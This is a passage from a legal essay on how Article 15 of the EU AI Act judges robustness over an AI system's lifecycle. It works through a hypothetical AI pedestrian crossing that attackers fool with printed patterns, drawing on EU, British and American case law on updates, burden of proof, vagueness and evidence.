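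Article 20 doesn't settle which date counts, because it applies only if the system fails to comply, and whether it complies can depend on the date chosen. But these articles would make little sense if compliance were judged only at the time of sale, because a provider would then have to monitor its system as it weakened over the years but would never have to repair it.

### Updates that need a new assessment

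A provider that wants to repair its system may first have to assess it again. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it changes the intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Software added to stop a new attack might trigger this rule, although the attack itself does not, because it leaves the system unchanged.

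CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains that the first assessment serves as the reference point for later changes. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define it. The provider of the crossing could declare in January that it will retrain the model on new attack patterns and release an update only if the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians does not rise. It could then send out a fix for a new pattern within days. A provider without such a plan might have to repeat the assessment while attackers use the pattern.

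A plan that covers every conceivable change would defeat the purpose of the rule, since updates can also do damage. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

A system's performance can also change without an update to the system itself. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation is and another to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse on the ward. The second system sets its alarm threshold according to the first system's score. If the first system's provider recalibrates that score, the alarms may become less reliable. The same could happen at the crossing if the camera's manufacturer changed how the camera compresses pictures. A provider that monitors only its own software would miss these changes.

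The transitional rule gives some providers a reason not to improve older systems. If a provider sold its crossing before 2 December 2027, Article 15 applies only once the design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Until then, a provider that adds radar might bring the whole crossing under the high-risk rules, which it would avoid by leaving the weak camera alone.

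### Factory permits and connected products

The Industrial Emissions Directive sets a fixed deadline for updating permits. Within four years after the Commission publishes new conclusions on the best available techniques for an industry, authorities must reconsider the permits of the plants concerned, and the plants must meet the new conditions. An authority must act sooner if the pollution is serious enough or if safety requires other techniques.

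Plant operators know from the start which finding counts and when they must comply. Four years is far too long for a printed pattern that anyone can copy, but the method would work with a shorter period. For example, an authority could announce that a fix is now part of the state of the art and give every provider 30 days to install it.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities on the day of sale. After that, the manufacturer must deal with new vulnerabilities "without delay" during a support period, usually through free security updates. The support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability.

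This division would suit Article 15, because a provider can control how fast it reacts to an attack but not when the attack appears. But the AI Act sets no support period. If the provider stops issuing updates after ten years and the city keeps the crossing in use for twenty, the provider will argue that the lifecycle ended with support, and the city will reply that it ends when the last camera is switched off.

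A provider can do less to fix a system it no longer controls. The Omnibus's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent reflects this. Under recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's text, what a provider must do after someone gets round its safeguards depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. A court could apply Article 15 the same way and expect more of a company that runs its model on its own servers, because that company can correct every copy overnight.

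### The crossing from January to September

Suppose the provider completes its assessment and sells the crossing in January 2028. To isolate the effect of time, assume that defence A, with its 8% miss rate, was the only defence that existed then. On 1 March, researchers publish a new pattern that raises the miss rate to 18%. On 1 June, a software fix that brings the rate back to 8% becomes available for €0.2 million a year. One pedestrian is injured in May. Another is injured in September because the provider has still not installed the fix.

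Between March and June, the provider can do only one thing, which is to advise the city to switch the lights back to push-buttons. This would cost €0.3 million in delays over the three months and prevent every injury caused by patterns. With ten dangerous attempts a year, 2.5 fall in that period, so at €0.5 million per injury the switch prevents harm worth

2.5 × 18% × €0.5 million = €0.225 million

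If cost and harm are weighed equally, the switch is not required. It is required under a disproportion factor of 2 or 3, which means that a measure must be taken unless it costs more than two or three times the harm it prevents. If publication doubled the number of attempts, the switch would be required even with equal weighting. The fix is an easier case because it costs €0.2 million and prevents €0.5 million of harm a year.

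| Reading of "possible" | January | March to May | From June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically feasible, whatever the cost | A is enough | switch to push-buttons, if a crossing without its AI still counts as working | install the fix at once |
| Reasonable cost, with a factor of 3 | A is enough | switch to push-buttons | install the fix |
| What the best systems achieve | A is enough | nothing, unless other cities have found a remedy | install the fix once it has worked elsewhere |
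| Separate limit of one injury a year from attacks | A is enough, at 0.8 | restrict or suspend the system, at 1.8 | install the fix and resume |

If only the day of sale counts, the provider complied with Article 15 in both cases, and the September victim is no better off than the May victim. This is the strongest practical argument against using that date. Liability law would already treat the two victims differently because of its rule on missing safety updates.

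If possibility is judged on every day of use, the provider was in breach at the time of the September injury on almost every reading. It can justify taking some time to test the fix, because a hasty update could make the lights fail in another way, but three months is hard to justify for software it can install remotely. It has a better defence if it offered the update in June and the city refused it. The comparative reading is the most lenient here, since a provider could wait for others to try the fix first.

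The May injury is harder to judge because no better software existed. The provider's best argument is therefore that the crossing was as resilient as possible. The reply is that the provider could still have told the city about the new pattern and the push-buttons. Both count under Article 15(4), which also covers organisational measures and backup plans. A provider that missed the publication altogether is in an even weaker position, because monitoring the system was part of its job.

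### The hacked tax agency

In the May case, much depends on who has to prove that nothing better was possible. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar question in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). Hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency and published the data of more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

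The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security from a data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the judgment as the first to deal specifically with that duty. The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR requires a level of security appropriate to the risk. It aims to reduce the risk of a breach and does not claim to eliminate it.
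2. A successful hack is therefore not enough to show that the security was inadequate.
3. The controller must be able to demonstrate that it complied, so it bears the burden of proving that its security was appropriate. Otherwise the victims' right to compensation would lose much of its effect.
4. The national court must identify the risks and then examine the measures themselves: their content, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. It may not stop at what the controller intended.

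The tax agency had also argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders, but such an attack does not automatically excuse the controller (European Law Blog, 2024).

In the judgment, the Court describes the required measures as intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", although the GDPR expressly lets controllers consider cost. So in EU law, "possible" can appear beside a cost limit without excluding it. This helps providers less than it seems to, because the Court was summarising a text that mentions cost, and Article 15 does not.

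The ruling on proof transfers more easily. Under Article 16 of the AI Act, if an authority makes a reasoned request, a provider must demonstrate that its system complies. The Court derived the controller's burden of proof from similar wording. The analogy is weaker in a claim for damages, because the AI Act requires providers to demonstrate compliance only to authorities and does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

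### A dumper truck and an electric gate

British safety law goes further and treats the injury itself as evidence. The law firm CMS gives the facts of the leading case in its note *R v Chargot*. In 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a building site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established the cause. His employers argued that the prosecution had to identify what they had done wrong.

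The House of Lords disagreed in 2008. Because the Health and Safety at Work Act prescribes a result, the prosecution has to prove only that people were not safe, and an injury at work is normally enough to prove this. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must identify the danger and prove that it existed.

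The Court of Appeal applied this in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a case that resembles the crossing. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a 16-centimetre gap beside an electric gate and pressed the button that opened it, and the gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped part of the case against the company that had installed the electrical parts, because he thought it could not have foreseen the danger. Putting the button there was common practice, and no standard prohibited it.

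The Court of Appeal let the prosecution continue. The prosecution did not have to prove that the company could have foreseen the risk, only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful. The company had a case to answer because there was a gap through which a child could open the gate. Under this approach, the provider would also have a case to answer over a pattern that anyone can tape to a lamp post, even if every other crossing had the same weakness.

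Requiring defendants to prove their innocence is controversial in criminal law. According to *Don't mention rights* (2008), a note on a New Zealand law blog, Lord Hope accepted in *Chargot* that there is no rule of thumb for when this is justified, but found it justified in that case. The European Court of Human Rights also permits presumptions against the accused, within reasonable limits.

### Who should carry the burden under Article 15

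The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. The EU Court draws no conclusion from the attack, while *Chargot* treats the injury as a prima facie breach. But a defendant that offers no evidence about its precautions loses under both.

| Proceeding | What the other side must show | What the provider or operator must show |
|---|---|---|
| An authority checks an AI system | reasons for its request | that the system complies |
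| An authority imposes a fine under the AI Act | probably the breach, and intent or negligence | its documentation, and any excuse |
| A victim of a hack sues under the GDPR | her damage, and that the alleged breach caused it | that its security was appropriate |
| A British prosecutor charges an employer | a real risk, beyond reasonable doubt | that it could not reasonably have done more |

There is good reason to make the provider prove what was possible, because it knows its own model, its suppliers' prices and the defences it tried, while a pedestrian knows none of this. But nobody can prove that no better defence exists anywhere. A court could therefore divide the burden. The provider would show which alternatives it examined and why it rejected them, and the other side could then name a specific alternative, such as defence B. The provider would have to address that alternative, but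 not every other defence an expert might think of. The American judges in the carmakers' case divided the burden in a similar way.

A court should be more careful with fines, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the presumption of innocence. An authority that wants to punish a provider will probably have to prove the breach, though it can use the provider's own documents to do so. If the evidence is inconclusive, the same crossing could therefore fail a compliance check without leading to a fine.

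### Whether the duty is too vague to punish

A provider can also object that nobody could have known what Article 15 required. American companies often raise this objection, and it succeeded in the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). LabMD tested tissue samples for cancer. Against company policy, its billing manager's computer had a music-sharing program, which exposed a file containing the personal data of 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" data-security programme.

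The federal appeals court struck down the order. Violating it could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day, so the company needed to know what the order required, but it did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice. Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a business-friendly legal group, explains that the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence to punish a violation, which it could never obtain under what the judges called an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". One expert would testify that reasonable security includes a certain measure, another would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them.

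"As resilient as possible" looks at least as indeterminate. But the Eleventh Circuit objected only to the order, not the underlying law. It assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security can be an unfair practice, and suggested that a narrow order to keep unauthorised programs off the company's computers might have been enforceable. Three years earlier, in *FTC v Wyndham*, another appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel group under the same open-ended law after hackers broke into the group's systems three times.

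An order to make the crossing "as resilient as possible" by October would only repeat the dispute, so European authorities would do better to order the provider to install the June fix or to reduce the miss rate to 8% in a named test. The provider would then know what to do, and a court could check whether it had done so.

EU law has its own requirement that penalties be foreseeable, based on Article 49 of the Charter and the principle of legal certainty, but the requirement allows a good deal of vagueness. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that only pharmacists could sell, even though French courts had disagreed about what counted as a medicine. The court held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals can be expected to take special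 care in assessing the risks of their work. The EU Court adopted this reasoning in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), when it upheld fines on a cartel of pipe manufacturers.

Because AI providers are professionals, this reply will usually defeat a general challenge to Article 15. It is weaker in borderline cases, because advice helps only if the adviser can find an answer. Any competent engineer would have told the provider to install the June fix, but until the Commission issues guidelines or a court rules, no lawyer could say with confidence whether Article 15 required defence B at an extra €9 million a year. A fair authority would punish the delay in installing the fix but, in the first case about B, would order an improvement without a fine. Once a court has decided whether B is required, later providers will have fair warning.

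### Evidence of what was possible

A court that follows the Bulgarian case has to examine the measures themselves, so a certificate that the provider ran a security test will not be enough. Buscemi and colleagues divide the evidence of compliance with the AI Act into controls, such as documentation and clear responsibilities, and tests of how the system behaves. A court needs both, because a weak system can be well documented or pass a test by luck.

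| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model | which attacks the provider's figure covers | that real attackers stay within those limits |
| Adaptive testing by outsiders | that a weakness exists, if they find one | that a better defence was possible, or that a system they failed to break is safe |
| Records of rejected defences and their costs | what the provider knew and considered, and when | that its estimates were right and its list complete |
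| Time needed to break the system | how much skill and effort the first attack takes | how easily others can repeat it |
| Incident response | how quickly the provider noticed and reacted | that the original design was good enough |

The provider should write down its threat model before the tests. Otherwise, it can adjust the assumptions until the result looks good. An authority can also compare the written assumptions with what happened. If the threat model excludes attackers who know the defence, but the provider described the defence in its published instructions for use, the exclusion was unreasonable from the start.

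Outside testers can show that a crossing is weak, but a weak system may still be the best that anyone can build. To prove that more was possible, they have to run the alternative against the same attackers. This takes more attempts than people might expect. Suppose the true rates are 8% for defence A and 5% for defence B. A test that should detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist, needs about

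(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

attempts on each defence. With 100 attempts each, A could easily come out ahead by chance. The results also have to come from the right period. If testers break the crossing in 2030 with a method from 2029, they have proved nothing about what the provider could have prevented in 2028.

Records are the best evidence of what seemed possible at the time. A dated note that B would cost €10 million a year and cause 1,825 needless stops is far more convincing than the same calculation made by a lawyer after the accident. But the provider chose which alternatives to list and may have left out the good ones. An opponent can check the note against suppliers' old price lists and the research published by then. If providers bear the burden of proof, they also have a reason to keep such records, even though victims may use them, because a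 provider without records has nothing to prove its case with.

The time needed to break a system is useful for comparing versions, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but it is weak evidence of resilience when attackers can share what they find. Suppose a skilled team needs 40 hours on average to find a pattern that fools the crossing. If a hundred teams search independently, and each is equally likely to succeed in any given hour, the first will succeed after an average of 24 minutes. Once that team shares the pattern, anyone with a printer can use it. A long time to break is better evidence when each target requires a new attack.

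An expert can explain such results, but the judge may not simply adopt the expert's conclusion. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court need not always order an expert report, and that a favourable report does not automatically prove that the security was appropriate. A recent review by an independent authority may make a new report unnecessary. For an AI system, "recent" would have to mean after the last important attack, so a favourable review from February would be of little use to the provider in May if an important attack had occurred in between.

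Incident records matter most for the time after the sale. They can show that the provider learned of the new pattern on 2 March, then warned the city and recommended the push-buttons on 4 March. If the city ignored the advice, the provider has a good defence against the May victim's claim. In September, the same log would count against the provider, because it would show that the provider had known about the danger for six months and the fix for three.
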